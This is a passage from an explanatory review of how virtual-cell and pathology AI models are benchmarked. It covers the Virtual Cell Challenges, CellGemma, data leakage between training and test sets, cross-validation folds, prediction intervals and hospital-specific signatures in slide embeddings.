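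On less familiar cancer lines, the overlap between the predicted and true lists of the 50 most affected genes fell by 21 per cent on average across nine models. The correlation fell by only 3 per cent, and the squared error improved slightly, so someone who checked only those two measures would conclude that the models had performed well. On less familiar donors, all nine models had correlations above 0.9 but found only about 17 of the 50 most affected genes.

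One of the nine was a linear model that adds only the same learned shift, s(p), to the control cells of every line. It still came third in the combined ranking for unseen lines and donors, behind two more complex models. PRNet was best at finding affected genes in the cancer lines, while BioLORD was best at predicting gene activity overall.

Mao and colleagues also tested new drugs on cell lines from the training data. When they held out drugs that differed in structure from those in training, two of the better models predicted the right direction of change for about 81 per cent of the affected genes. But the predicted responses were less than 30 per cent of their true size. A laboratory screening for strong drug effects could easily miss a good candidate if it relied on the predicted sizes.

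### Do foundation models describe perturbed cells better?

In *Effective Biological Representation Learning by Masking Gene Expression*, Kenyon-Dean, Selega and colleagues (2026) tested how well 16 foundation models, including their own, TxFM, represent cells' responses to gene knockdowns. They gave each model RPE1, HepG2 and Jurkat cells that had already undergone one of 2,392 knockdowns. The score for the resulting embeddings averages six tasks, such as identifying the knockdown with a linear probe and recovering known relationships between genes. This score doesn't directly measure prediction, because the model receives the measured response as its input.

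Gene counts with only standard normalisation scored 36.3, and randomly shuffled labels scored 19.4. Of the 13 models that other groups had pretrained on large collections of cells, only State's cell encoder scored higher than the normalised counts, at 36.4. Geneformer scored 19.9, barely above the shuffled labels, and scGPT scored 29.0.

TxFM scored highest, at 39.1, after training on only 1.4 million samples, which its developers chose for variety and distinct responses to perturbations. The same design scored 35.6 when trained on 57 million cells from an atlas, so the choice of data mattered more than the amount. This is consistent with the plateaus found in cell-type naming. A simple linear method trained on TxFM's 1.4 million samples scored 36.7, higher than all 13 outside models.

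The training data for TxFM included K562 cells with knockdowns, measured by a method similar to the one used for the test lines. When Kenyon-Dean and colleagues removed all K562 cells from the training data, the score dropped to 36.7, still barely above the best outside model. The developers reported these figures themselves, and their company uses such models in drug discovery.

### The first Virtual Cell Challenge

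The Arc Institute runs a public competition, the Virtual Cell Challenge, in which teams predict the unreleased results of Arc's experiments. In the first challenge, in 2025, teams received the results of some gene knockdowns in H1 stem cells and had to predict the results of others in the same cells, so it did not test predictions for a new cell line. According to Arc's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted results and more than 300 made a final entry.

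Arc scored entries on discrimination, recovery of affected genes, and mean absolute error across all genes. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025), a blog post written near the deadline, describes how some participants multiplied their scores by increasing the variance of their predictions or taking logarithms. Random data treated this way sometimes scored higher than the top models.

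Part of the explanation lies in the discrimination score, which ranked measured responses by their total absolute distance from the prediction. Let a be the predicted change in a gene and b the measured one, and multiply every prediction by a large number k. Once each ka outweighs b,

|ka − b| = k|a| − sign(a) × b

The first term is the same for every knockdown being compared, so the ranking now depends only on whether the predicted directions fit the measured changes. If the predicted changes are instead all close to zero, the nearest measured response will tend to be the weakest one, whichever knockdown caused it. Exaggerating the predictions can therefore improve the score even when the model captures the biology no better.

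The third measure should have penalized exaggerated predictions, because they have large absolute errors. But almost every entry did worse than the baseline on that measure, and Arc had capped the penalty, so an entry far worse than the baseline lost no more than one slightly worse. The best teams therefore concentrated on the other two scores.

Arc Institute does not quite consider the discrimination score's behaviour a bug, and notes that teams still needed real biological signal to find the affected genes. But it added a separate prize for the best average rank on seven measures, and Altos Labs won it. A BioMap Research team, which won the main prize, found that deep learning alone did not reliably beat statistical baselines, so it gave its model simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in training. Arc concluded that models did not yet consistently outperform naive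 baselines across all the measures.

### Three new lines in 2026

Arc changed the task and the scoring for its second challenge. It measured gene knockdowns in six cell lines from different tissues, three for a public leaderboard and three for the final test. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams received only control cells from each line and a list of genes, but could train on any other data. Arc ranked the entries on six measures, partly to make it harder to tune predictions to the score.

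Researchers chose this task because many cells of medical interest, such as rare types or diseased cells that do not grow well in a dish, are difficult or impossible to perturb in the laboratory. A model that could transfer results from convenient cell lines to those cells would be very useful.

The final test had 300 knockdowns in three cell lines. In November, the sequencing-machine maker Illumina (2026) announced that its BioInsight AI Lab had won the competition. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports the scores, the methods and Arc's analysis.

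| Team | Score | Measured responses it drew on | How it adapted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina | 0.4399 | Its Billion Cell Atlas, covering more than 200 cell lines | Statistical weighting of earlier experiments by relevance |
| FlowState (two independent researchers) | 0.3348 | 222 datasets from 128 studies | Separate modules for the direction and size of each change, without a pretrained foundation model |
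| X-team (Xaira Therapeutics) | 0.3263 | Earlier CRISPRi experiments | Combined them with predictions from X-Cell, a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, and corrected for bias |

All three teams started from the effect of the same knockdown in other cell lines and then adjusted it for the new line. They could do this because nearly all the knockdowns had already been measured in other lines. Public K562 data covered 277 of the 300 genes, and data from two other lines covered 298.

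Illumina's data may explain much of its large lead, as a member of its team said after the contest. The teams differed in both data and method, so we can't tell from the ranking which mattered more. Still, FlowState used carefully cleaned data from other people's experiments and beat a well-funded company, which suggests that a large foundation model is not yet essential.

DeepTech深科技 reports that Arc analyzed the top ten models' predictions for the leaderboard lines. For the same knockdown, a model's predictions for different lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of only 0.55. The models captured much of the response that the lines share but underestimated how much the lines differ. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that current models add little information beyond a direct measurement in another line.

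Even a good model's predictions should be somewhat more alike across cell lines than the real responses are. If nothing in the control cells indicates how a line will depart from the average, the best prediction for every line is the average. In the invented example, if a model predicted the shared part perfectly and half the variance of the peculiar part, its predictions for two lines would correlate at 0.55/(0.55 + 0.225), or 0.71. By the same reasoning, similarities of 0.77 and 0.89 would mean that the models had predicted about 36 and 15 per cent of the peculiar part, and less if some of the predicted differences were wrong. Part of the gap may also be measurement noise, which makes real experiments look less alike than the underlying biology.

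The models also produced far too many false positives. A knockdown typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, but Illumina's winning model predicted a median of about 500 on the leaderboard lines. Even if it found every affected gene, fewer than one in ten of its predicted changes would be real, so it would be a poor guide for a laboratory that wanted a short list of genes to follow up. X-team predicted fewer changes, with a median of roughly 130.

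Performance was clearly worse on U-87MG, a brain tumour line, than on the other two final lines. A knockdown in U-87MG changed a median of 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two. An average over the three lines would hide the worse performance from someone planning to work on brain tumours.

### CellGemma

On 1 December 2026, Google DeepMind and academic partners published CellGemma, a model meant to address the problem of the average. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained the language model on more than 564 million cell profiles, then fine-tuned it on ten datasets with 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines. CellGemma starts from the average response and lists only the genes that should go higher or lower than that, so the training concentrates on these differences.

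CellGemma's developers compared it with eight other methods in 32 held-out settings. It recovered 49 per cent of the achievable signal, against 33 per cent for the population average and 31 per cent for the best published model with similarly broad coverage. "Achievable" allows for imperfect agreement between repeat experiments. Google's announcement, *CellGemma*, describes the result as nearly 50 per cent more signal than a simple average. This is the relative gain from 33 to 49 per cent, an increase of 16 percentage points.

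These are the developer's own figures, and only some of the 32 settings involve an unseen cell line. Others hold out a drug, a gene, a donor or a whole class of drugs. For a new line, an average over many different perturbations is fairly easy to beat, as the K562 test showed, but the average for the same perturbation in other lines is much harder to beat. An entry in a future Virtual Cell Challenge would provide a comparison that Google did not design.

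CellGemma's developers went further than those of most of these models by using it to choose new experiments. CAR T cells are immune cells engineered to attack cells carrying a particular surface protein, and they fail when a tumour displays too little of it. Wang and colleagues looked for ways to make thyroid cancer cells display more of one such protein, GPNMB. They used CellGemma to virtually screen nearly 20,000 gene knockdowns and 15,000 compounds, then tested some of the suggested drugs on cell lines with little or no GPNMB.

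Several of the drugs raised GPNMB levels, and the CAR T cells then killed more cancer cells. In one experiment that Google shows, the CAR T cells eliminated tumour cells that they could not clear without the drug. None of the tested perturbations had been in the training or evaluation data. These results are better evidence of usefulness than another benchmark score, but how much CellGemma helped depends on how often drugs chosen another way would have worked. The experiments took place in laboratory dishes, and the size of the effect varied between thyroid cancer lines.

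## How unseen is the held-out group?

A held-out group is often partly familiar to the model. The pretraining data may include the organ, and the training set may include the test patients under other labels, untreated cells from a "new" cell line, or a close relative of the held-out organ or line. Developers may also keep adjusting a model until its test score rises. A test with one of these problems can still be useful, but its score supports a narrower claim than "works on unseen organs".

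### One archive for training and testing

Many pathology models are pretrained on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public US archive of tumour slides from many hospitals, and many benchmarks take their test sets from it. In the extreme case of Midnight, about 12,000 TCGA slides were enough to train a competitive foundation model, according to *OpenMidnight* (2026). Midnight's training data therefore probably includes many of the slides in any benchmark built from TCGA.

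*A Distributional Robustness Margin for Pathology Foundation Models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) compares the embeddings of 20 pathology models. A model scores well if it places a tile closer to the same kind of tissue from other hospitals than to different tissue from the same hospital. One of the models, Midnight, came first on tiles from TCGA but seventh on Camelyon, a set of lymph-node slides that only one of the 20 models is known to have used in pretraining.

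That looks like a benefit of familiarity, and Grisi and colleagues accept that overlap may explain part of it. But their further analysis suggests that Midnight would still have led without the overlap, though by less. The nine models with TCGA in their pretraining data barely differed from the rest. So pretraining on the test archive does not always inflate a score by much, but anyone who cites the score should still check for overlap.

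Outsiders often can't check whether a model was trained on the test data. *A Clinical Benchmark of Public Self-Supervised Pathology Foundation Models* (2024) includes tasks from the New York cancer hospital whose slides were used to train Virchow, and the researchers could not rule out that some of the test slides were among them. They had also pretrained their own models on 423,563 slides from 42 organs. Because they had the full list of those slides, they could make sure none were in the test.

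### Familiar patients, new questions

Some pathology models answer written questions about a slide, such as what type of tumour it shows. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the patients in popular tests of these models also appear in the training data. This was easy to check for TCGA slides, because each has a code that identifies the patient and hospital.

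Every patient in the test set of the WSI-VQA benchmark also appears, with different questions, in the training set of another benchmark, WSI-Bench. Two models, WSI-LLaVA and MLLM-HWSI, were trained on WSI-Bench data, so their published WSI-VQA scores include no new patients. Within WSI-Bench itself, 83.1 per cent of test patients are also in the training set. WSI-VQA's own training and test sets share no patients, although both draw on the same hospitals.

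A patient included in the training data is not unseen just because the test questions are new. A model that has learned the patient's tumour type and grade from one set of questions may be able to use them to answer another. Embeddings also retain information about the individual patient. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify patients from the embeddings of TITAN, a model that summarises whole slides. The probe identified the right patient 20 per cent of the time, 65 times the rate expected by chance.

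It is less clear how much the overlap raises scores. WSI-LLaVA scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher on patients from its training data than on new ones, but there were few new patients. The largest gap comes from a subset with only 14 answers about new patients, where one more correct answer would have closed nearly all of it. In the largest of the four subsets, the gap was 3.8 points, with a rough 95 per cent interval from −10 to +17. Zhang and colleagues describe the subsets as independent, but one consists of uterine cancers and another of those same cancers plus colon cancers.

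Published scores also leave it unclear whether patient overlap improved the models' results. SlideChat scored 81.2 per cent with no patients shared between its training data and the benchmark, while WSI-LLaVA scored 82.5 per cent with 92 per cent of the patients shared. PathGen-LLaVA scored only 46.5 per cent with 94 per cent shared. The audit gives convincing evidence of the overlap but much weaker evidence of its effect on these models. Closer overlap can have a large effect. In an earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, putting tiles from the same patient in both the training and validation sets inflated accuracy by up to 41 percentage points.

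For a test on a held-out organ, developers should search the training set for the test patients as well as the organ's name, since one of those patients may have another slide in the set under a different label.

### Four tests on three cell lines

With drugs and cell lines, "unseen" can mean quite different amounts of missing data. Maleki, Huetter and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning of Single-Cell Foundation Models Enables Zero-Shot Molecular Perturbation Prediction*, ran four tests on one dataset of 188 drugs and three cancer cell lines. Their method, scDCA, leaves scGPT frozen and trains small extra layers that take in information about the drug. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all of scGPT. The scores are R² for the 20 genes each drug changed most.

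| Test | Data available in training | scDCA | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 70% of the drugs, in all three lines | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| New pairing of drug and line | Half of all the pairings | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| New line, "few-shot" | The other two lines and 10% of the data from the test line | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| New line, "zero-shot" | The other two lines and perhaps untreated cells of the test line | 0.82 | 0.51 |

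Maleki and colleagues call both of the last two tests "unseen cell line", but ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.81 when it had a tenth of the test line's data and 0.51 when it had none. A reader who saw only the 0.81 would badly overestimate how well the method works on a line with no drug data. Maleki and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the tests because the splits differ, but the different splits are unlikely to explain the whole drop of 0.30.

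The last row is marked "perhaps" because Maleki and colleagues give two descriptions of the test that do not quite agree. In the main text, they say training included no observations from the test line. In an appendix, they say they reserved the whole line for testing "except the negative control measurement", meaning its untreated cells. In the blog review *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025*, ekernf01 (2025) takes this to mean that the model had the untreated cells during training. ekernf01 also describes similar tests for TxPert and State, in which the new line supplies control cells but no treated ones.

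Giving the model untreated cells from the held-out cell line can match real use. A laboratory with a new cell line can sequence its untreated cells far more easily than it can test 188 drugs on them, and the model needs those cells as input anyway. But if the untreated cells were also in the training data, the published score applies to a laboratory that retrains the model on its own untreated cells. A laboratory that downloads the model and uses it without retraining may get worse results.

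The 0.82 is also less impressive than it looks. ekernf01 notes that a simple baseline scored above 0.65 in most cases in an earlier paper that seems to use the same measure. Maleki and colleagues did not compare scDCA with the average response of the other cell lines to the same drug, the baseline that has proved so hard to beat.

### What "unseen drug" means in StateXDiff

*StateXDiff* (Shi, Que and colleagues, 2026) reports better predictions for unseen cell lines, unseen drugs and combinations of drugs. Readers have to work through the methods to find out what "unseen drug" means.

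The split is strict. The researchers removed every cell treated with a held-out drug from the training and validation data, whatever the dose or cell line. StateXDiff therefore could not use the single-cell data to learn the drug's effect from a weaker dose or another cell line.

But StateXDiff also learns from L1000, an outside database of drug responses that records the activity of 978 genes, averaged over a population of cells. In a separate pretraining step, a network learns to give a drug's chemical structure an embedding close to those of the drug's L1000 responses. StateXDiff receives only a held-out drug's structure when predicting its effect, but if L1000 included that drug, the network may already have learned what that structure does to cells.

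Shi and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they call the test "single-cell unseen-drug generalization" and write that L1000 may cover the held-out drugs. In the main text, though, they write that they excluded the test drugs from this pretraining to prevent leakage. These statements seem to contradict each other if they describe the same experiment, and a reader would have to ask the researchers or inspect the code to find out what was done.

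They sensibly allow the overlap because many compounds have L1000 profiles, while single-cell measurements are still scarce. A laboratory choosing among such compounds would also have the L1000 data, so the test resembles its task. But a chemist who has just made a new molecule has no L1000 profile for it, so the test may be too easy for that use.

One experiment in the paper suggests how much the outside data help. The researchers replaced the usual description of each drug with one based on chemical structure alone, without L1000 or databases of drug targets. For unseen drugs, the share of the 100 most affected genes that StateXDiff recovered fell from 0.219 to 0.192, while the correlation rose slightly, from 0.239 to 0.254. So even if L1000 did cover the test drugs, the advantage seems to have been small. These figures are only a rough guide, because the main results give a share of 0.140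 and a correlation of 0.756 for what appears to be the same test.

The description of the test on unseen cell lines has a similar gap. Shi and colleagues write that they used no cells from a held-out line for training or validation. But they also fine-tuned SCimilarity, the network that turns each cell into an embedding, on "the target dataset", and they don't say whether they removed the held-out lines first.

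### Measuring distance instead of trusting a name

Even when the held-out group is absent from training, a similar group may be present. Of the three cell lines that Maleki and colleagues used, A549 comes from a lung cancer and MCF7 from a breast cancer, but both are adenocarcinomas, cancers of gland-forming tissue. scDCA did worst on K562, the leukaemia line, as one would expect of the only line that isn't an adenocarcinoma. It scored 0.77 on K562, 0.81 on A549 and 0.88 on MCF7. But two rival methods, BioLORD and SAMS-VAE, did worst on A549, even though they had trained on MCF7. Shared cancer type is evidently not a reliable measure of how far a test is from the training data.

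A better approach is to find the most similar training case for each test case and report how similar the two are. Chemists often measure this with Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural features two drugs share divided by the number found in either. If one drug has 40 features, another has 50, and they share 30, the similarity is 30/(40 + 50 − 30), or 0.5. Maleki and colleagues found that for 88 per cent of their unseen drugs, the nearest training drug had a similarity of 0.4 or less, a common threshold for calling a structure new.

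The measure has to suit the task. As Shi and colleagues point out, similar molecules can act on different targets, and very different molecules can affect the same pathway. A chemically new drug may therefore have a familiar effect. For cell lines, the activity of untreated cells is probably more informative than the tissue of origin, and VCBench used that activity to choose its harder test lines.

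With images, researchers can measure distances between embeddings, but those distances depend on more than the organ. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity between TITAN's embeddings of different slides, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average was 0.23 for slides from different hospitals, 0.74 for different patients at the same hospital, and 0.90 for two slides from one patient. Some of the similarity within a hospital comes from staining and scanning, and some may come from the tissue, since a hospital may have contributed mostly one type of cancer. A kidney slide could therefore seem close to the training data only because the same laboratory had prepared some of the training slides.

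A developer can sort the test cases by these distances and report the score for each band. If the AUROC falls from 0.95 for the nearest third of cases to 0.80 for the farthest, a hospital with unusual cases should expect a score closer to 0.80, even if the average looks good.

### Random folds and clustered folds

Developers can also use similarity to decide which cases to hold out. In ordinary cross-validation, they divide the data at random into, for example, five parts called folds. They train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. If a slide supplies ten tiles, a random division almost never puts them all in one fold, so most test tiles closely resemble a tile in the training set.

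Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared random folds with folds made as different from each other as possible. They grouped the embeddings of each class's tiles into five clusters of similar images and put each cluster in a different fold. Each model was therefore tested on tumours and healthy tissue that looked different from those it had trained on. They tested twelve pathology foundation models and two older networks, all frozen with a linear probe trained on top, using tiles of bowel tissue (NCT), prostate biopsies (PANDA), lymph nodes (PatchCamelyon) and tissue from many organs (PanNuke).

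On average, AUROC was 0.02 lower with clustered folds on NCT and 0.23 lower on PanNuke. AUROC fell by about 0.07 on average for the larger and mid-sized foundation models, such as Virchow2. It fell by as much as 0.36 for some older or smaller models, whose scores varied more from fold to fold.

Yajnik and colleagues attribute the large drop on PanNuke to patients and slides that appear in both the training and test data. If so, much of the 0.23 drop reflects a random-fold score that was too high. Clustered folds can also be harder than clinical use, because every tumour in the test fold belongs to a cluster missing from training, while a hospital would normally also see many tumours that resemble the training data. The drop therefore does not mean that the models fail on most new tissue.

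Clusters also have no names. A hospital knows which patients a kidney score applies to, but nobody can say in advance which cluster its patients will resemble. The average loss of 0.07 is useful for comparing models and as a warning about random folds, but it does not predict the loss at any particular hospital. It also comes only from classifying small tiles, not from diagnosing whole slides or patients.

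### Choosing the best of many versions

A held-out organ stops being unseen once developers use its score to choose between versions of a model, however different the organ is from the training data. Suppose a team has 20 equally good versions, whose scores on the kidney differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the team reports the highest of the 20 scores, it will be about 0.02 too high on average. That is more than the gap between the top three entries in the 2025 competition on atypical mitotic figures. Readers can't detect this if a paper reports only the final version.

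Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping part of each test set private and limiting how often a team can submit. They also recommend that developers upload their models to a closed server, so that nobody receives the test data. The MIDOG organisers did much the same, and the Arc Institute kept the final cell lines of its 2026 challenge separate from those on the public leaderboard. But limits on submissions do not protect against a badly designed score, as the exaggerated predictions in Arc's first challenge showed.

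A team without access to a private test can hold out two organs. It can use one to choose between versions of its model and leave the other alone until the end.

### Six organs and a seventh

Suppose a developer has avoided all these problems and tested a detector on six organs that really are new to it. The AUROCs, which are invented, are 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.72, with an average of 0.88. A hospital that wants to use the detector on a seventh organ needs a prediction interval, the range in which one new result is likely to fall. If scores vary between organs according to a normal distribution, the interval is

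mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the six scores, 0.084, and n is the number of organs. The multiplier t is 2.57 for a 95 per cent interval based on six results. This gives 0.88 ± 0.23. The upper end would be 1.12, above the maximum score of 1, because the normal distribution is only an approximation, so the interval runs from 0.65 to 1. The detector could be excellent on the seventh organ or quite poor.

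The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average is much narrower, from 0.80 to 0.97. It describes the average over many organs of this kind, so it would mislead a hospital interested in only one organ.

Testing more patients per organ would hardly help. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03 because the number of patients is limited, removing that error completely would raise the lower end of the prediction interval only from 0.65 to 0.67, because most of the spread comes from real differences between organs. Testing 30 organs with the same average and spread would raise the lower end to 0.71. Beyond 30 organs, adding more would make little difference, and the developer would do better to find out why one organ scored 0.72.

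The result also depends heavily on which organs the developer tested. Without the organ that scored 0.72, the interval would have run from 0.83 to just under 1, and the developer could have reported that a score below 0.83 was unlikely. Someone who then tried the detector on the missing organ would have found that it performed worse than expected. The formula also assumes that the organs were chosen at random, which is rare in practice.

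Real tests can have even fewer groups. The zero-shot result for scDCA comes from three cell lines, with scores of 0.77, 0.81 and 0.88. Maleki and colleagues report an average of 0.82 with a standard error of 0.032, but by the same formula, the 95 per cent prediction interval for a fourth line would run from about 0.54 to the maximum of 1. They acknowledge that the small amount of public data makes it hard to evaluate models on new cell lines.

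## Does a score change because of the organ, or because of the hospital or laboratory?

We often can't tell from one score whether the organ or the hospital caused a change, because the held-out organ also came from a different hospital. The hospital can have a large effect because embeddings from pathology models contain information about where a slide was made as well as what is on it. A classifier trained on them can end up classifying a slide by its hospital. Developers have found ways to weaken this effect but not eliminate it, and some corrections also remove real biological information.

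### Two organs at two hospitals

Two causes are confounded when they change together, so that nobody can separate their effects. Suppose a developer trains a cancer detector on organ A at hospital 1, then tests it on four groups of new patients. The AUROCs are invented:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Organ A | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Organ B | 0.93 | 0.80 |

If the developer has only organ A from hospital 1 and organ B from hospital 2, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.80, and the new organ seems to explain the whole drop. With scores for all four combinations of organ and hospital, we can see that changing the organ lowers the score by only 0.02 at either hospital, while changing the hospital lowers it by 0.13 for either organ. A developer who saw only the 0.95 and the 0.80 might spend a year collecting slides of organ B, when slides from more hospitals would have helped far more.

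The two drops don't always add up to the total. If organ B at hospital 2 had scored 0.70, changing the hospital would have lowered the score by 0.13 for organ A and 0.23 for organ B. The total drop of 0.25 would then include 0.10 that arises only when both change, perhaps because hospital 2's stain hides a detail that matters only in organ B.

Many tests on held-out organs fill only the first and last cells of the table. The astrocytomas in the 2022 MIDOG challenge came from a new laboratory and were scanned on a new scanner, and in the study of autoimmune tissue the organ, disease and stain all changed together. This is hard to avoid with rare tumours, because a few specialist centres treat most of them. But testing a familiar organ from the new hospital is usually easy, since a hospital that can supply slides of a rare tumour almost certainly has breast slides too. If a breast-trained detector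 does equally badly on those, the rare tumour is probably not the main problem.

### Where the hospital signature comes from

Laboratories freeze tissue or preserve it in formalin, and each method leaves its own artefacts. The stain recipe and staining time affect the colours. Scanners differ in calibration, resolution and file compression. Patients also differ between hospitals. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) call the combined result a site-specific signature in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*.

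A neural network trained to name the hospital that had submitted a slide to TCGA had an average AUROC ranging from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for one type of kidney cancer. A network given clinical details such as age, ancestry and tumour stage instead of the image averaged only 0.623, so the patient differences captured in clinical records explain little of the first network's performance.

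Colour differences are an obvious possible cause, and many developers try to remove them with stain normalisation, in which software adjusts the colours of every image to a common standard. This helps only partly. In Howard and colleagues' tests, the AUROC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.85 with every method they tried, including converting the slides to greyscale. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, found a similar problem in the embeddings of foundation models, which they call feature contamination. A classifier trained on embeddings from UNI, one such model, identified the right hospital out of 13 for 68 per cent of breast-cancer images, and for 50 per cent after stain normalisation.

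Scanners seem to account for some of the rest. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* shows how a model called Phikon-v2 clusters lymph-node tiles from five Dutch hospitals. Tiles from the three hospitals that used the same model of scanner form a single cluster. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner, and their tiles form two separate clusters.

The hospital signature also carries over from one organ to another. Lin and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from images of 27 cancer types, then tested its embeddings on lung and kidney cancers left out of training. A classifier using those embeddings identified the correct hospital for 76 per cent of lung images, from 12 hospitals, and 82 per cent of kidney images, from 8. Holding out an organ therefore does not remove hospital cues if the slides come from the training hospitals. If hospital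 1 mostly treats advanced cancers, whatever the organ, a model that learned on organ A to associate that hospital's slides with advanced disease could also do well on organ B by recognising the hospital.

### Keeping each hospital in one fold

Howard and colleagues proposed a simple precaution for models trained and tested on TCGA. In ordinary cross-validation, slides from one hospital end up in both the training and test folds. They kept each hospital's slides in one fold, and used an optimisation program to group the hospitals so that each fold had a similar share of patients with the feature the model was predicting. They analysed each type of cancer separately, so the organ stayed the same and only the hospital changed.

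One study compared ordinary cross-validation folds with folds that kept each hospital's data together, using 58 features of patients and tumours. Keeping hospitals together lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that models could predict with ordinary folds, they could no longer predict 20.

Scores for predicting features that pathologists can see under the microscope, such as tumour grade, mostly held up well. But the AUROC for predicting the genetic ancestry of breast-cancer patients fell from 0.798 to 0.507, close to guessing. The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast-cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. Models trained with ordinary folds were more likely to misclassify its European-ancestry patients as having African ancestry, presumably because the models could identify the hospital from its slides.

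*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A developer who holds out kidney cancer will therefore find no kidney site codes in the training set, even though the same hospitals may have supplied lung cancers under other codes.

### The robustness index

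A site-preserving split tests a finished classifier. Edwin de Jong, Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen looked for a way to test a foundation model's embeddings before anyone builds a classifier on them. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, they took 2,000 TCGA tiles from five medical centres and five cancers, each from a different organ, and calculated what they call the robustness index:

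1. Use the model to turn every tile into an embedding.
2. For each tile, find the 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings.
3. Count how many of these neighbours show the same cancer, and how many come from the same centre.
4. Add up each count over all the tiles, and divide the first total by the second.

If the average tile has 30 neighbours with the same cancer and 40 from the same hospital, the index is 30/40, or 0.75. An index above 1 means that tiles the model treats as similar share a cancer, and so an organ, more often than they share a hospital.

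Of the ten foundation models, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, scoring 1.2. The original Virchow scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings from any of these models identified the centre for at least 93 per cent of tiles, but the cancer for no more than 83 per cent.

To trace the errors, the researchers also classified each tile by a vote among its nearest neighbours and, when the result was wrong, checked whether the neighbours that had voted for it came from the same centre as the tile. They did this for breast and colon cancer, the two cancers with tiles from all five centres, so about 20 per cent of these neighbours would have come from the tile's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent of the closest ones did.

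This version of the index has a weakness. A neighbour with the same cancer and from the same centre adds to both counts, which pulls the index towards 1 without showing which similarity mattered. A larger study by an overlapping team, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced the PathoROB benchmark, which uses a revised index:

index = SO / (SO + OS)

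SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from a different centre, and OS is the number with different biology from the same centre. The index ignores all other neighbours. It ranges from 0, where the centre dominates, to 1, where biology dominates.

In a June 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, Kömen and colleagues tested 20 foundation models on 28 classes of tissue and tumour from 34 centres, and found robustness deficits in all of them. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, classifiers could tell which hospital a tile came from with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy, using the models' embeddings. Larger models trained on more varied data and models trained on both images and text did best.

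Grisi and colleagues independently calculated the revised index for 20 models. On the Camelyon lymph-node tiles, Virchow2 scored 0.81 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.02. DINOv2, a model trained on everyday photographs, scored 0.56, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models. But it was the worst at telling tumour from healthy tissue, so a high index is not enough to make a model useful.

They also found that the index covers less of the data than it appears to. A tile counts only if at least one of its nearest neighbours is of type SO or OS, and on Camelyon only 10 to 46 per cent of tiles met this condition, depending on the model. Their own measure covers every tile by searching further out until it finds neighbours of both types. It ranks the models in nearly the same order. Even with Virchow2, 13 per cent of tiles remained at risk, because they were at least as close to the wrong kind of tissue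 from their own hospital as to the right kind from another.

### When hospital and disease go together

A hospital signature is dangerous when it helps predict the answer in the training data. If a cancer centre supplies most of the tumours and a general hospital most of the healthy tissue, a model can score well in training by recognising the hospital. In an example BIFOLD gives from the PathoROB study, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

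In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 3,200 healthy tiles from one Dutch hospital and 3,200 tumour tiles from another, then tested them on tumour tiles from the first and healthy tiles from the second. With embeddings from existing pathology models, the AUROC was nearly 0, so the classifiers ranked almost every tumour tile below almost every healthy one. Classifiers using the same embeddings did well when both hospitals supplied equal numbers of healthy and tumour tiles for training.

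No real clinic would be an exact reversal of the training data, so this result shows how strongly classifiers can rely on the hospital, not how often they will fail. Lin and colleagues included a more realistic version. They used embeddings from Virchow to tell types of lung cancer apart on small image patches:

| Training and test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same hospitals in both, each supplying all the cancer types | 0.89 |
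| Test on new hospitals | 0.86 |
| Each training hospital supplies only one cancer type; test on new hospitals | 0.76 |
| Each hospital supplies one cancer type in training and a different one in the test | 0.61 |

The change of hospital alone lowered the score by only about 0.02 before rounding. Tying each hospital to one type of cancer in the training data lowered it by another 0.10, although the test hospitals were new in both cases and their signatures could not reveal the cancer type. Some of what the classifier learned in training was apparently about hospitals instead of cancers. A developer who sees a poor score on a new hospital should therefore check the training data as well as the new hospital's slides.

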